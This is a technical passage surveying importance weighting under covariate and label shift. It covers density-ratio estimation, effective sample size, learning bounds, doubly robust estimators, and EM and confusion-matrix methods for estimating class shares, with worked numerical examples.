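The cap is essential because the conversion magnifies errors near the limit. With α = 0.5, a relative ratio of 1.98 gives a weight of 99, and 1.99 gives 199. The classifier is equally sensitive, since with equal sample sizes w_0.5(x) is twice η(x).

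Liu and colleagues assume that the relative ratio is smooth, with a smoothness index ι of at least ½, and that the source average of w^M is finite for some M above 2. The error of the estimated weights then shrinks like N^(−κ), where N is the number of unlabelled inputs from each population and

κ = (1 − 4/M) · ι / (2ι + 1).

The theorem allows any M above 2, but this exponent is positive only if M is above 4. If all moments are finite and ι = 1, the rate comes close to N^(−1/3).

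Estimating accurate weights takes far more data than the regression that uses them. With n labelled examples, matching the best possible rate for known weights at every level of smoothness considered requires about n^(1 + 1/(2ι)) unlabelled inputs from each population. Ignoring constants, 1,000 labelled examples require about 32,000 unlabelled inputs from each population if ι = 1, and a million if ι = ½. That much data may be realistic for web text, but hardly for hospital records.

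*Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (Xu, Yu and Huang, 2025) gives error rates for neural networks trained with the least-squares or the logistic loss. With d input variables and a ratio of smoothness β, the squared error shrinks like N^(−2β/(2β + d)), up to logarithmic factors, which is nearly the best possible rate. For β = 2, halving this bound takes 2.4 times as much data with one variable and 64 times as much with twenty. Direct estimation therefore still needs far more data in high dimensions, unless the ratio is very smooth or simple.

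Their theorem allows w to grow like a power of x, but it requires large weights to be rare, with the probability of a weight above t falling at least exponentially in t. A gamma source and target with w(x) = x meet this condition, but, as Xu and colleagues point out, the two normal distributions with w(x) = exp(x − ½) do not. This normal pair satisfies Liu and colleagues' moment condition, but their proofs also require the inputs to lie in a bounded region. The logistic loss needs the further assumption that weights close to zero are rare too.

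### Chains of intermediate distributions

If the two populations are far apart, a classifier separates them almost perfectly but learns little about the size of the ratio. Suppose the source is normal with mean 0 and the target is normal with mean 6, both with standard deviation 1, so that w(x) = exp(6x − 18). Only about one in 1,000 inputs from either population falls on the other's side of the midpoint at 3, so many classifiers with very different probabilities fit the samples equally well.

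Benjamin Rhodes and colleagues proposed telescoping, which divides this comparison into easier ones. Kimura and Bondell (2024), in *Density Ratio Estimation via Sampling along Generalized Geodesics on Statistical Manifolds*, describe the underlying identity. For any bridge distributions p_1, ..., p_K,

q(x)/p(x) = [p_1(x)/p(x)] · [p_2(x)/p_1(x)] · … · [q(x)/p_K(x)].

Blending a source input x with a target input x' gives a bridge input √(1 − a²) · x + a · x', with a rising from 0 to 1. In the example, five bridges with a = 1/6, ..., 5/6 have normal distributions with means 1 to 5. Neighbouring distributions are one standard deviation apart, so even the best classifier for each pair is wrong 31% of the time, and there is plenty of overlap to learn from. The six ratios between neighbours are exp(x − ½), exp(x − 1½), ..., exp(x − 5½), and their product is exp(6x − 18).

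Errors multiply along the chain. If each of the six estimates is 10% too high at some input, the product is 77% too high. Adding bridges also has diminishing returns. In one of Kimura and Bondell's tests, which used a more general kind of bridge, going from 10 bridges to 100 lowered the average absolute error only from 35.4 to 34.1.

A good estimate of w cannot supply missing data either. The largest of 1,000 source inputs would typically be about 3.2, and nearly all target inputs are larger.

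### Neural networks that memorize the samples

A flexible network can lower these losses without learning the ratio. Under least squares, it can output 0 at every source input in the sample and a huge number at every target input. The sample version of ½ E_p[ŵ²] − E_q[ŵ] then falls without limit. KLIEP has the same weakness, because its constraint applies only at the source inputs. With the logistic loss, the network separates the two samples and its odds approach zero or infinity. Training needs the weights at the source inputs, and these may all be close to zero.

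Most remedies limit the estimated ratio. Xu and colleagues cap it slightly above log N. Masahiro Kato and Takeshi Teshima proposed a different correction in 2021, which *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (Jiao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) cites as a way to control overfitting. If w never exceeds a bound C, then p(x) − q(x)/C is never negative, and one part of the expected loss cannot be negative either. When the sample version of that part drops below zero, the network must be fitting the sample rather than the distributions, so the correction stops further decreases from lowering the training loss. The analyst has to choose C without knowing w.

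### Weights in a learned feature space

Many shifts are unrelated to the outcome. If one hospital's records contain more scans from one machine, the weights will reflect this even if the machine does not affect the diagnosis. Jiao and colleagues therefore reduce the inputs to a few features R(x) and estimate the ratio of the feature distributions.

The features are sufficient if x carries no further information about y once R(x) is known. The target risk of any predictor that uses only R(x) then equals its weighted source risk with the weight

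w_R(u) = E_p[ w(x) | R(x) = u ],

the average of the full weights over all source inputs with the same features. Averaging removes variation that is irrelevant to y. An earlier example had ten independent inputs, each shifted as in Shimodaira's regression, and a largest weight of about 400,000. If only one of these inputs affects y, the largest feature weight is 3.64.

The method has three stages, each using a separate part of the data. It first learns features R(x) from labelled source examples, rewarding dependence between R(x) and y. It then trains a classifier to separate source from target features and converts its odds into weights. Finally, it fits the weighted predictor. With r features, n examples for each of the last two stages and smoothness β throughout, the bound on the excess logistic loss shrinks like n^(−β/(2β + r)), up to logarithmic factors. If the weights are estimated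 from all d inputs instead, d replaces r in the exponent. For β = 2, halving the bound takes eight times as much data when the weights are estimated from two features, and 4,096 times as much when they are estimated from twenty inputs.

These rates hold if w is bounded above and below and the learned features are exactly sufficient. On six synthetic and real data sets, the method had the highest average accuracy of four variants, which differed in whether they used learned features and where they estimated the weights.

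If the features lose information about y, covariate shift in x may no longer be covariate shift in R(x). Suppose a disease affects 30% of smokers and 10% of others, and the features record age but omit smoking. If 20% of old patients smoke in the source and 60% in the target, the risk for an old patient is 14% in the source and 22% in the target. Weights based on age cannot correct this difference. Jiao and colleagues' general bound therefore contains a term proportional to the average gap between the two populations in the probability of y given the features, and more data for the weights or the predictor does not reduce it. Weights based on all of x would remain valid for a predictor that uses only age, but estimating them would again be subject to the slower rate.

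## Why large weights make estimates unreliable

Exact weights make the weighted average right in expectation, but the average then depends mostly on the heavily weighted examples, so it varies more from sample to sample. Estimating the weights adds further error.

### The effective sample size

Take n source examples with losses ℓ_i and weights w_i, and suppose every loss has variance σ², whatever its weight. The weighted average Σ w_i ℓ_i / Σ w_i then has variance

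σ² · Σ w_i² / (Σ w_i)².

An unweighted average of N examples has variance σ²/N. The two are equal when N is

n_eff = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²,

which is the effective sample size. It equals n if all weights are the same, and it is close to 1 if a single example has almost all the weight. True weights average 1 over the source, so in a large sample Σ w_i is about n and Σ w_i² is about n · E_p[w²]. This gives

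n_eff ≈ n / E_p[w²].

In the age example, E_p[w²] = 0.8 × 0.625² + 0.2 × 2.5² ≈ 1.56, so 1,000 source patients are equivalent to 640 target patients. Reddi, Póczos and Smola (2015), in *Doubly Robust Covariate Shift Correction*, call the formula a rule of thumb. It gives too high a number here because the classifier errs most often on the old patients, who have the large weights. The exact variance of (1/n) Σ w_i ℓ_i is (E_p[w²ℓ²] − R_q²)/n, which is 0.25/n in this example. With patients drawn from the target, the variance would be 0.109/n, so the 1,000 source patients are equivalent to only about 438 target patients.

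In Shimodaira's cubic example, the mean squared weight, E_p[w²], is about 2.39, so 100 source observations have an effective sample size of about 42. If ten independent inputs each shift this way, the mean squared weight is 2.39¹⁰, or about 6,200, and 10,000 observations have an effective sample size of less than two.

Swapping the two populations makes the mean of w² infinite. The source now has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3, and the target has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5. Far from the centre, q(x)² falls roughly like exp(−4x²) and p(x) like exp(−5.6x²), so q(x)²/p(x) grows without limit. Overlap still holds, since both densities are positive everywhere, and the weighted average is still unbiased. But 21% of target inputs lie above 0.9, and we would expect only one or two of 1,000 source inputs in that region to represent them.

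Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010) show in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* that, for normal distributions, the weights have finite variance only if the source's standard deviation is more than 0.707 times the target's. They tested this on a classification problem with two inputs and exactly known weights. Weighted training soon produced a good classifier when the ratio of source to target standard deviation was 0.75, but at a ratio of 0.3 the error was still close to 50% with 5,000 training examples.

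The weights can also all be too small. In the earlier example of two normal distributions with means 0 and 6, more than half of all samples of 1,000 source inputs have an average weight below 0.01, although the true mean is 1. In such a sample, a classifier that is always wrong would appear to err less than 1% of the time. An average weight far below 1 therefore suggests that the estimate is unreliable.

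### A learning bound for known weights

Cortes and colleagues measure the shift with the Rényi divergence of order α,

D_α(q‖p) = 1/(α − 1) · log₂ Σ q(x) · (q(x)/p(x))^(α−1),

and write d_α for 2 to the power D_α. For α = 2 this is

d_2 = Σ q(x)²/p(x) = E_p[w²],

so the effective sample size is n/d_2. As α increases, d_α rises towards B, the largest weight.

Let R̂_w(h) be the average weighted loss of a fixed model h, with losses between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ,

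R_q(h) ≤ R̂_w(h) + 2B · log(1/δ)/(3n) + √(2 · d_2 · log(1/δ)/n).

The proof uses Bernstein's inequality, which bounds the error of an average using its variance and its largest possible term. The part of the bound with B shrinks like 1/n, so the part with d_2 matters more in large samples.

This bound is much tighter than bounds that use only B if the largest weights are rare. In the example with ten inputs, B is about 400,000. To guarantee with 95% probability that the true risk is at most 0.1 above the estimate, this bound requires about 16 million examples, while a bound that uses B alone requires tens of trillions. This bound also covers a choice among N models if log N is added to log(1/δ).

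If the weights are unbounded but d_2 is finite, there is still a guarantee, with an error term of order √d_2 · n^(−3/8), ignoring logarithms and the complexity of the model class. Halving this term takes 6.3 times as much data instead of four times. If d_2 is infinite, as in the swapped example, the theorem gives no guarantee. For bounded weights, Cortes and colleagues also proved a lower bound. If the class contains a model that is always wrong and the sample is large enough, there is a fixed positive probability that some model's weighted error is off by at least √((d_2 − 1)/(4n)). Any guarantee that covers every model in such a class must therefore depend on d_2.

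### Errors in the weights

In practice the weights are estimates. *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory* (Cortes, Mohri and colleagues, 2008) analyzes how much small errors in the weights change the trained model. The paper defines an algorithm as distributionally β-stable if, for any two sets of weights on the same sample, the losses of the two resulting models differ at every point by at most β times the distance between the sets. The models' target risks then also differ by at most this amount.

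Algorithms that minimize a weighted loss plus a penalty λ‖h‖² in a kernel feature space are stable in this sense, because the penalty keeps the model from following every change in the data. If the kernel is Gaussian and the distance between two sets of weights is the sum of their absolute differences, β is at most L²/(2λ), where L is an upper bound on how fast the loss changes with the prediction. If L = λ = 1 and two sets of weights, each adding up to 1, are 0.1 apart, the risks differ by at most 0.05. With λ = 0.01, the bound on this difference is 5, which is useless for a loss that never exceeds 1.

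The remaining task is to bound the error in the weights. One simple method divides the inputs into groups and estimates P(s=1|x) as the share of each group that entered the training data. The weight is the inverse of this share, so errors matter most where selection is rare. The resulting bound on the difference in risk is of the order

(B²/λ) · √(log k / n₀),

where k is the number of groups, B is the largest true or estimated inverse probability, and n₀ is the number of people in the smallest group, selected or not. A million records do little for this bound if the smallest group has ten members.

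For kernel mean matching, the bound depends on the condition number of the kernel matrix K, the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest. Two nearly identical source inputs make the smallest eigenvalue close to zero. The method can then move weight from one input to the other with almost no effect on the feature average, so closely matching the feature averages no longer guarantees accurate individual weights.

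Cortes and colleagues compared the two methods on nine regression data sets, using the leaves of a decision tree as groups. They made selection depend on a random direction in the inputs, so that each standard deviation along that direction multiplied the odds of selection by about 55. For five of the data sets, the table shows the mean squared error divided by the variance of the outcome.

| Data | No weights | True probabilities | Groups | Kernel mean matching |
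|---|---|---|---|---|
| bank32nh | 0.903 | 0.610 | 0.635 | 0.691 |
| cpu-small | 0.682 | 0.477 | 0.408 | 0.531 |
| Abalone | 0.654 | 0.551 | 0.623 | 0.709 |
| California housing | 0.395 | 0.360 | 0.375 | 0.595 |
| puma8nh | 0.685 | 0.674 | 0.641 | 0.903 |

The group weights beat unweighted training on all nine data sets, but kernel mean matching did so on only five. Kernel mean matching beat unweighted training in every test by Huang and colleagues, but they varied the kernel width between data sets, while the researchers here used one rule to set it for all nine. The results probably overstate the benefit of weighting in general, because the researchers tried ten directions for each data set and reported the one where the true probabilities helped most.

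### Why target inputs may not be enough

A learner cannot always tell from unlabelled target inputs whether weighting will help. Ben David and colleagues illustrate this with classifiers that predict 1 below some threshold and 0 above it. Suppose source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and target inputs between 0.9 and 1. The source labels are 0 between 0.7 and 0.9, and 1 everywhere else. Unweighted training puts the threshold at 0.7, since this misclassifies only 10% of the source, so it predicts 0 for the whole target. Weighted training uses only source examples above 0.9, so it predicts 1 for the whole target. Weighting therefore reduces the target error from 100% to zero if the target labels are all 1, but raises it from zero to 100% if they are all 0, and the learner receives the same data in both cases.

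The second case violates covariate shift because inputs above 0.9 have different labels in the two populations. The proof restores the assumption by placing source and target inputs at alternating points in that interval. The source then contains no target inputs, so either set of target labels is consistent with covariate shift. In either case, some threshold also does well on both populations. The only missing condition is similarity between the input distributions.

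A second construction keeps covariate shift and makes the input distributions similar, but drops the condition that some classifier does well on both populations. It alternates source and target points over the whole range, so every interval has almost the same probability under p and q. All source labels are 0, and the target labels are either all 0 or all 1. If they are all 1, no threshold does well on both populations. In both constructions, for any learner and any sample sizes, some labelling makes the learner misclassify at least half of the target with probability at least one half.

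These constructions lack overlap, but Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples* (2012), found that learning can be hard even with excellent overlap. Their lower bound, as Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, states it, assumes covariate shift, weights no larger than 2, and a very simple model class that contains a perfect classifier for the target. Let |X| be the number of possible inputs. For some such class, no algorithm can reach error ε with probability 1 − δ on every problem of this kind if the labelled and unlabelled samples together have fewer than

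√((1 − 2(ε + δ)) · |X|)

members. With 50 yes-or-no variables and ε = δ = 0.1, this is about 26 million.

Even when no weight exceeds 2, a learner may need a lot of data to find out what the weights are. Variance is not the obstacle in this case, since weights of at most 2 leave an effective sample size of at least n/2 from n labelled examples. Suppose the source is uniform over a finite set X of inputs, and half of them, with no pattern, have label 1 while the rest have label 0. The target covers either exactly the inputs labelled 1 or exactly those labelled 0, so the weight is 2 on one half and 0 on the other. A learner that knew the weights could determine the target's label from one labelled example of positive weight. Without them, it has to find a target input that also occurs in the labelled source sample. With n labelled source examples and m unlabelled target examples, the expected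 number of matches is about nm/|X|, so samples of equal size need about √|X| examples each. A smaller labelled sample is enough if the unlabelled one is correspondingly larger, and Ben-David and Urner likewise found that most of the required data can be unlabelled.

Cortes, Mohri and Medina (2014) describe these results as worst-case lower bounds on the sample size. Real labels usually have a pattern, and similar inputs tend to have similar labels. Under an assumption of this kind, Ben-David reports a guarantee for a method that gives each target input the label of its nearest source input. The method needs no weights and no target inputs for training. Its error is at most twice the best possible, plus terms that depend on how smoothly the labels vary. The part that depends on the sample size n shrinks like n^(−1/(d+1)) for d input features. Halving that part takes four times as much data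 with one feature, and about two million times as much with twenty.

### Overlap with many variables

Basing the weights on an additional variable never reduces E_p[w²]. The weight based on fewer variables is the average of the full weights over everyone with the same values of those variables, and averaging never increases the mean square.

If the variables are independent, their values of d_2 multiply. Suppose each of ten yes-or-no variables is "yes" for 20% of the source and 50% of the target, like old age in the running example. The mean of w² is then 1.56¹⁰, or about 87, so 1,000 records have an effective sample size of about 12. With twenty such variables, the mean is about 7,500. About one target member in a thousand has "yes" on all of the first ten variables, compared with one source member in ten million. Overlap holds in theory, but a real source data set will contain no one with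 that combination.

Small shifts in many variables also add up. With 100 independent normal inputs, a shift of 0.083 standard deviations in each halves the effective sample size. Correlated variables usually add less, and a variable adds nothing if its distribution given the others is the same in both populations. Still, according to *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019), the source typically does not cover the target in high-dimensional problems.

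Weighting requires both selection on observables and overlap, but recording more of the reasons why people entered the data makes selection on observables more plausible while worsening overlap. A hospital that records why doctors ordered a test may find that they tested almost everyone with certain combinations of symptoms.

### Capping and normalizing

The most common fix is to cap (or clip) the weights, replacing w(x) with min(w(x), c). The mean square of the capped weights is at most c, so the variance is finite. Capping introduces bias, because the average leaves out part of the loss wherever w(x) exceeds c. In the swapped example, a cap of 10 ignores 25% of the target's probability. A cap of 100 still ignores 12% and allows up to ten times as much variance. Shimodaira's powers and relative density ratios also accept some bias to reduce variance. Minimax classifiers avoid large weights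 because they are optimized for the worst labels that the source data allow.

Cortes and colleagues tried capping the weights in their two-input problem with the ratio of 0.75. Nothing changed until they capped the largest 1% of the weights, and then accuracy fell. They expect caps to help less when the large weights are correct than when they are estimation errors. They got better results by sorting the examples by weight, dividing them into groups, and giving each example its group's average weight. This method ranges from unweighted training, with one group, to full weighting, with one example per group. They chose the number of groups by cross-validation, and training converged faster than with the full weights.

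Capping has some theoretical support. *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation* (2026) cites a proof by Ma and colleagues that kernel ridge regression with capped weights attains the best possible rate whenever the mean of w² is finite.

Another fix is to normalize the estimate by dividing Σ w_i ℓ_i by Σ w_i instead of n. The estimate then always lies between the smallest and the largest loss, so the classifier that is always wrong gets an error rate of 100%, as it should. In the age example, normalizing makes the 1,000 source patients as useful as about 489 target patients, up from 438. Normalizing introduces some bias, but the bias disappears as the sample grows. It also doesn't prevent a few large weights from dominating. With means 0 and 6, the estimate would still depend almost entirely on the few largest inputs in the sample. Since the divisor is the same for every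 model, normalizing doesn't change which model has the lowest weighted loss.

### Adding an outcome model

The plug-in method that Yu and Szepesvári compared with kernel mean matching uses an outcome model f̂(x) instead of weights. Doubly robust estimators combine the two:

(1/m) Σ_j f̂(x'_j) + (1/n) Σ_i ŵ(x_i) · (y_i − f̂(x_i)).

The first part is the model's estimate for the target, and the second uses the weighted source data to correct the model's errors.

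In the age example, let y be 1 if the classifier errs on a patient and 0 otherwise, so the true target average is 12.5%. Suppose the estimated weights are 0.75 for the young and 2 for the old, instead of 0.625 and 2.5. Weighting alone then gives 11.0%. Suppose the outcome model correctly predicts a 5% error rate for the young but predicts 18% for the old instead of 20%. The model alone then gives 11.5%. Combining the two adds a correction of 0.2 × 2 × 0.02 = 0.8 points to the model's estimate and gives 12.3%, which is closer to the true average than either estimate alone.

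Kato, Matsui and Inokuchi (2024), in *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation*, use the same idea to train a regression model g. They minimize

(1/n) Σ_i ŵ(x_i) · [ (y_i − g(x_i))² − (f̂(x_i) − g(x_i))² ] + (1/m) Σ_j (f̂(x'_j) − g(x'_j))².

To see why this tolerates an error in one part, let f(x) be the true average outcome and v(x) the variance of y around it. The expected value of (y − g)² at x is (f − g)² + v. By the weighting identity, the target average of (f̂ − g)² equals the source average of w · (f̂ − g)². Subtracting the true target risk from the expected value of the criterion leaves

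E_p[ (ŵ − w) · ((f − g)² − (f̂ − g)²) ] + E_p[ (ŵ − w) · v ].

The last term does not depend on g, so it has no effect on which g is best. The difference of squares factors, and the first term becomes

E_p[ (ŵ − w) · (f − f̂) · (f + f̂ − 2g) ].

This is zero if either the weights or the outcome model is exactly right. If both are slightly wrong, their errors multiply, so two errors that each shrink like n^(−1/4) contribute one that shrinks like n^(−1/2), the usual rate for known weights. Kato and colleagues estimate ŵ and f̂ on one half of the data, apply them to the other half, and swap the halves, so that the estimation errors stay independent of the examples in the formula.

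The protection is weaker for testing a model than for training one. If f̂ is right and ŵ is wrong, the term with v remains, so the criterion selects the right g but gives the wrong value for its risk.

*Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation* proves a finite-sample bound that contains the same product of errors. However, the bound assumes that the model class contains the true relation, and Shimodaira had found that large samples need no weights in that case.

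Kato and colleagues tested their estimator with 1,000 source and 500 target examples, two inputs, and a quadratic true relation. They also tried unweighted kernel ridge regression, a flexible method. The table shows the mean squared errors, each of which includes about 1 from noise.

| Form of g | No weights | Weights | Doubly robust | Flexible regression alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (wrong) | 7.30 | 3.82 | 3.09 | 1.03 |
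| Quadratic (right) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.08 | 1.03 |

The doubly robust estimator did best among the linear models, except when the model's form was right, where it did slightly worse than the others. The flexible regression, which needed no weights, did far better than any linear model. Kato and colleagues therefore recommend their method when the final model has to be simple. They attribute most of its gain to the flexible model inside it.

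The method of Reddi and colleagues has the same name but works differently. It first fits the model without weights, which gives coefficients θ₀, and then fits it again with weights while penalizing the distance from θ₀:

minimize Σ_i ŵ_i · (y_i − θ · Φ(x_i))² + λ‖θ − θ₀‖².

When the effective sample size is small, the penalty keeps a few heavily weighted examples from moving the fit far. If the unweighted fit is poor, enough weighted data can still correct it. The method's theoretical advantage requires bounded weights and two solutions that are closer to each other than to zero. As Reddi and colleagues acknowledge, that advantage is also based on comparing upper bounds. Where the target has inputs unlike any in the source, the weighted fit has no examples to weight, and the outcome model of Kato and colleagues has to extrapolate.

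## Label shift and weights from a classifier's predictions, from 2002

Estimating a weight for every input takes a lot of data when the inputs have many variables. Label shift avoids this problem because the weight w(y) = q(y)/p(y) depends only on the class, so a task with ten classes has ten weights however many variables each input has. Since 2002, most methods have estimated the target's class shares q(y) from the predictions that a classifier trained on the source makes for unlabelled target inputs.

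### When the label causes the inputs

Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, gave a general reason to expect label shift in some tasks and covariate shift in others. They assumed that the mechanism that turns a cause into its effect carries no information about how common each cause is. If the causes become more or less common, there is no reason to expect the mechanism to change. If the mechanism stays the same, a change in the causes produces covariate shift when x causes y, where the mechanism is p(y|x), and label shift when y causes x, where it is p(x|y). Their example of y causing x is a handwritten digit, where a person's intention to write a 7 produces the image. Postcodes from another town may contain more 7s, but the people there probably draw them in much the same way.

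The reverse conditional can change, as the earlier example of coughing patients showed. According to *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022), a conditional distribution should stay the same only in the causal direction.

This argument assumes that no unobserved variable affects both x and y. Lipton and colleagues point out that if one does, neither label shift nor covariate shift holds exactly. Selection can also break label shift, even where y plainly causes x. If a clinic examines only people who cough, all its patients cough, whether sick or healthy, so p(x|y) differs from that of the general population. Schölkopf and colleagues mention selection by an effect among the cases in which both factors change, and credit Storkey with describing these cases.

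### Correcting the classifier's probabilities

If the class weights are known, a classifier that gives correct probabilities for the source needs no retraining. Under label shift, Bayes' rule gives

q(y|x) = p(x|y) · q(y) / q(x) = w(y) · p(y|x) · p(x)/q(x).

The factor p(x)/q(x) is the same for every class, so it disappears when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1:

q(y|x) = w(y) · p(y|x) / Σ w(y') · p(y'|x),

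where the sum runs over all classes y'. Tian, Zhang and Zhao (2023), in *ELSA*, build on this formula, which reduces the whole correction to estimating the weights.

Take a disease that affects 10% of source patients and 30% of target patients. The weights are 0.3/0.1 = 3 for the sick and 0.7/0.9 ≈ 0.78 for the healthy. A patient whom the classifier gives a 50% chance of being sick then has a chance of

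3 × 0.5 / (3 × 0.5 + 0.78 × 0.5) ≈ 0.79.

The correction multiplies every patient's odds of being sick by 3/0.78 ≈ 3.86, so any patient whose original probability was above about 21% is now more likely to be sick than healthy. For logistic regression, the correction adds ln 3.86 ≈ 1.35 to the intercept, the same kind of adjustment that King and Zeng made for wars.

Class weights are also less prone to extreme values than weights based on x. A class's share of the target is at most 1, so w(y) is at most 1/p(y), which is 10 for the sick in this example. The mean squared weight is 0.1 × 3² + 0.9 × 0.78² ≈ 1.44, so 1,000 source patients have an effective sample size of about 690.

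### The EM algorithm

Manski and Lerman took the population shares from outside statistics. In 2002 Marco Saerens, Patrice Latinne and Christine Decaestecker published a way to estimate them from unlabelled target inputs. Their method uses the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm, a standard way to fit models when a variable is missing, in this case the target label. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, describe the method as two alternating steps.

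1. Start with the source shares as the estimate of q(y).
2. Correct the classifier's probabilities for every target input with the formula above, using the current estimate of q(y).
3. Average the corrected probabilities over all target inputs. The averages are the new estimate of q(y).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

Suppose the classifier gives only two probabilities, 64% for patients it flags as sick and 2.3% for the rest, and both are correct for the source. It flags 27.5% of the target patients. Their first average over the target patients is 0.275 × 0.64 + 0.725 × 0.023 ≈ 19.3%, above the algorithm's starting estimate of 10%. Correcting the probabilities for a prevalence of 19.3% raises them to 79% and 4.8%, and their average to 25.3%. The next estimates are 28.0%, 29.2% and 29.7%, approaching 30%.

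The algorithm looks for the class shares that make the target inputs most likely. Under label shift, the density of a target input is

q(x) = Σ p(x|y) · q(y) = p(x) · Σ w(y) · p(y|x),

so maximizing the likelihood means maximizing the target average of log Σ w(y) · p(y|x), subject to Σ w(y) · p(y) = 1 and nonnegative weights. This is the KLIEP problem with the classifier's probabilities in place of the Gaussian bumps. The objective is concave, so it has no inferior local maximum in which the search could get stuck, and other optimization methods work as well as EM.

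### Solving for the weights with a confusion matrix

The EM algorithm relies on the classifier's probabilities. The black box method of Lipton and colleagues needs only the predicted classes, and it can be used even if the classifier is biased or inaccurate.

Let ŷ be the class that a fixed classifier predicts for x. The prediction depends on x alone, and x has the same distribution within each class in both populations. The classifier therefore makes the same errors at the same rates within each class: q(ŷ|y) = p(ŷ|y). It follows that

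q(ŷ) = Σ q(ŷ|y) · q(y) = Σ p(ŷ|y) · q(y) = Σ p(ŷ, y) · w(y),

where the sums run over the true classes y. There is one such equation for each predicted class. The left side is the share of target inputs that receive the prediction ŷ, which requires no labels. The numbers p(ŷ, y) form the confusion matrix C, and labelled source data that the classifier did not train on supply them. With μ for the list of target prediction rates, the system is Cw = μ, and its solution is w = C⁻¹μ.

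Suppose a classifier flags 80% of the sick and 5% of the healthy, and 10% of source patients are sick. Its confusion matrix is

| | Sick | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted sick | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 |
| Predicted healthy | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 |

In the source, the classifier flags 8% + 4.5% = 12.5% of patients. In the target, it flags 27.5%, so the equations are

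0.08 · w(sick) + 0.045 · w(healthy) = 0.275

0.02 · w(sick) + 0.855 · w(healthy) = 0.725.

The solution is w(sick) = 3 and w(healthy) ≈ 0.78, and the target prevalence is 3 × 10% = 30%. With two classes there is also a direct formula for the prevalence:

(0.275 − 0.05) / (0.8 − 0.05) = 0.30.

Counting the flagged patients would give 27.5%, which is close here by luck. If only 1% of the target were sick, the classifier would flag 5.75% of patients, most of them healthy. Epidemiologists had corrected screening test results this way since the 1960s, as Lipton and colleagues acknowledge. Their contributions include error bounds and the use of modern classifiers, which reduce an image to one predicted class.

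The analyst can use the weights to correct the classifier's probabilities or to retrain it with each source example weighted by its class, though this retraining may not work for deep networks. A finite sample can produce negative weights for classes that are rare in the target. For example, if the classifier flagged 3% of the target, which is less than its false positive rate, the estimated prevalence would be −2.7%. A negative weight would reward the model for errors on that class, so Lipton and colleagues replace it with zero.

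They compared the black box method with kernel mean matching, which Kun Zhang and colleagues had adapted to label shift in 2013. On images of handwritten digits, the black box method's error appeared to fall faster as the data grew. The kernel method's large matrix limited it to about 8,000 examples.

### The smallest singular value

The estimate fails if C has no inverse. A classifier that flags 20% of the sick and 20% of the healthy flags 20% of any population, so prevalence cannot be estimated from its predictions. Schölkopf and colleagues had stated the general condition that q(y) can be recovered from q(x) only if no two label distributions lead to the same input distribution.

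A matrix can also be close to having no inverse, and its smallest singular value σ measures how close. This is the smallest change in the prediction rates that a change of length 1 in the weights can produce. If σ is close to zero, very different weights lead to almost the same predictions. Lipton and colleagues proved that, for n source examples, m target examples and k classes, with high probability

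‖ŵ − w‖² ≤ (A/σ²) · (‖w‖² · log n / n + k · log m / m),

where A is a constant. The source sample has to be large compared with 1/σ² for the bound to apply. The first term comes from errors in the confusion matrix and grows with the size of the true weights. The second comes from errors in the target prediction rates.

For the classifier in the example, σ is about 0.079. A perfect classifier would have σ = 0.1, the share of the rarest class, so a better classifier could not improve the bound much. The bound would be far worse if the classifier flagged 30% of the sick and 20% of the healthy, because σ would be about 0.012 and 1/σ² about 43 times larger. The prevalence formula would then divide any error in the target rate by 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 instead of 0.75. With 1,000 target patients and exactly known error rates, the standard error would be about 13 percentage points instead of 1.9.

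An analyst can compute σ from labelled source data alone, and so can choose whichever of several classifiers has the largest σ. Lipton and colleagues suggest making no correction if σ is below a chosen threshold. They also advise anyone who can choose the training examples to include equal numbers from each class, which keeps the possible weights small. With a balanced source, σ in the example would rise to 0.37. If a class is so rare that the classifier never predicts it, C has a row of zeros. Using average predicted probabilities instead of predicted classes may solve this, as may merging the class with another.

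In 2019 Kamyar Azizzadenesheli and three colleagues added a penalty on the distance between the weights and 1. When data are scarce, the penalty moves the estimate toward no correction, which introduces bias but reduces variance. In the example, a squared-distance penalty with a strength of 0.001 lowers the weight of the sick from 3 to about 2.7. A strength of 0.006, about σ², lowers it to 2.0.

### Why calibration matters

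The EM algorithm needs correct probabilities, but modern neural networks tend to give overconfident ones. Suppose half of the source patients are sick, and a classifier correctly classifies 80% of the patients in each class but always reports 90% confidence. If 10% of the target patients are sick, it labels 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 26% of them as sick. Maximum likelihood treats the 90% as correct and finds the prevalence that would produce this rate, (0.26 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1) = 20%, twice the true value. The black box method uses the measured accuracy of 80% and gets (0.26 − 0.2)/(0.8 − 0.2) = 10%.

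Amr Alexandari, Anshul Kundaje and Avanti Shrikumar reported in 2020 that maximum likelihood did worse than the black box method on ordinary neural networks, but clearly better on suitably calibrated ones. The usual calibration method, temperature scaling, divides the logarithms of all the probabilities by one number, then rescales the resulting probabilities to sum to one. This makes an overconfident classifier less confident. Their version also adds a constant for each class, which can correct a tendency to overestimate particular classes. Both calibration methods fit these numbers to held-out source labels.

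Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, explained the result. Let z = f(x) be the list of probabilities that the classifier gives for x. Label shift holds for z just as it does for x, so

q(z) = Σ p(z, y) · w(y) = p(z) · Σ p(y|z) · w(y).

If the classifier is calibrated, p(y|z) is the probability listed for y in z. EM then maximizes the correct likelihood of z, apart from a term that does not depend on the weights. The classifier does not have to use all the information in x, as long as it is calibrated and its average probabilities form an invertible confusion matrix, which the black box method also requires.

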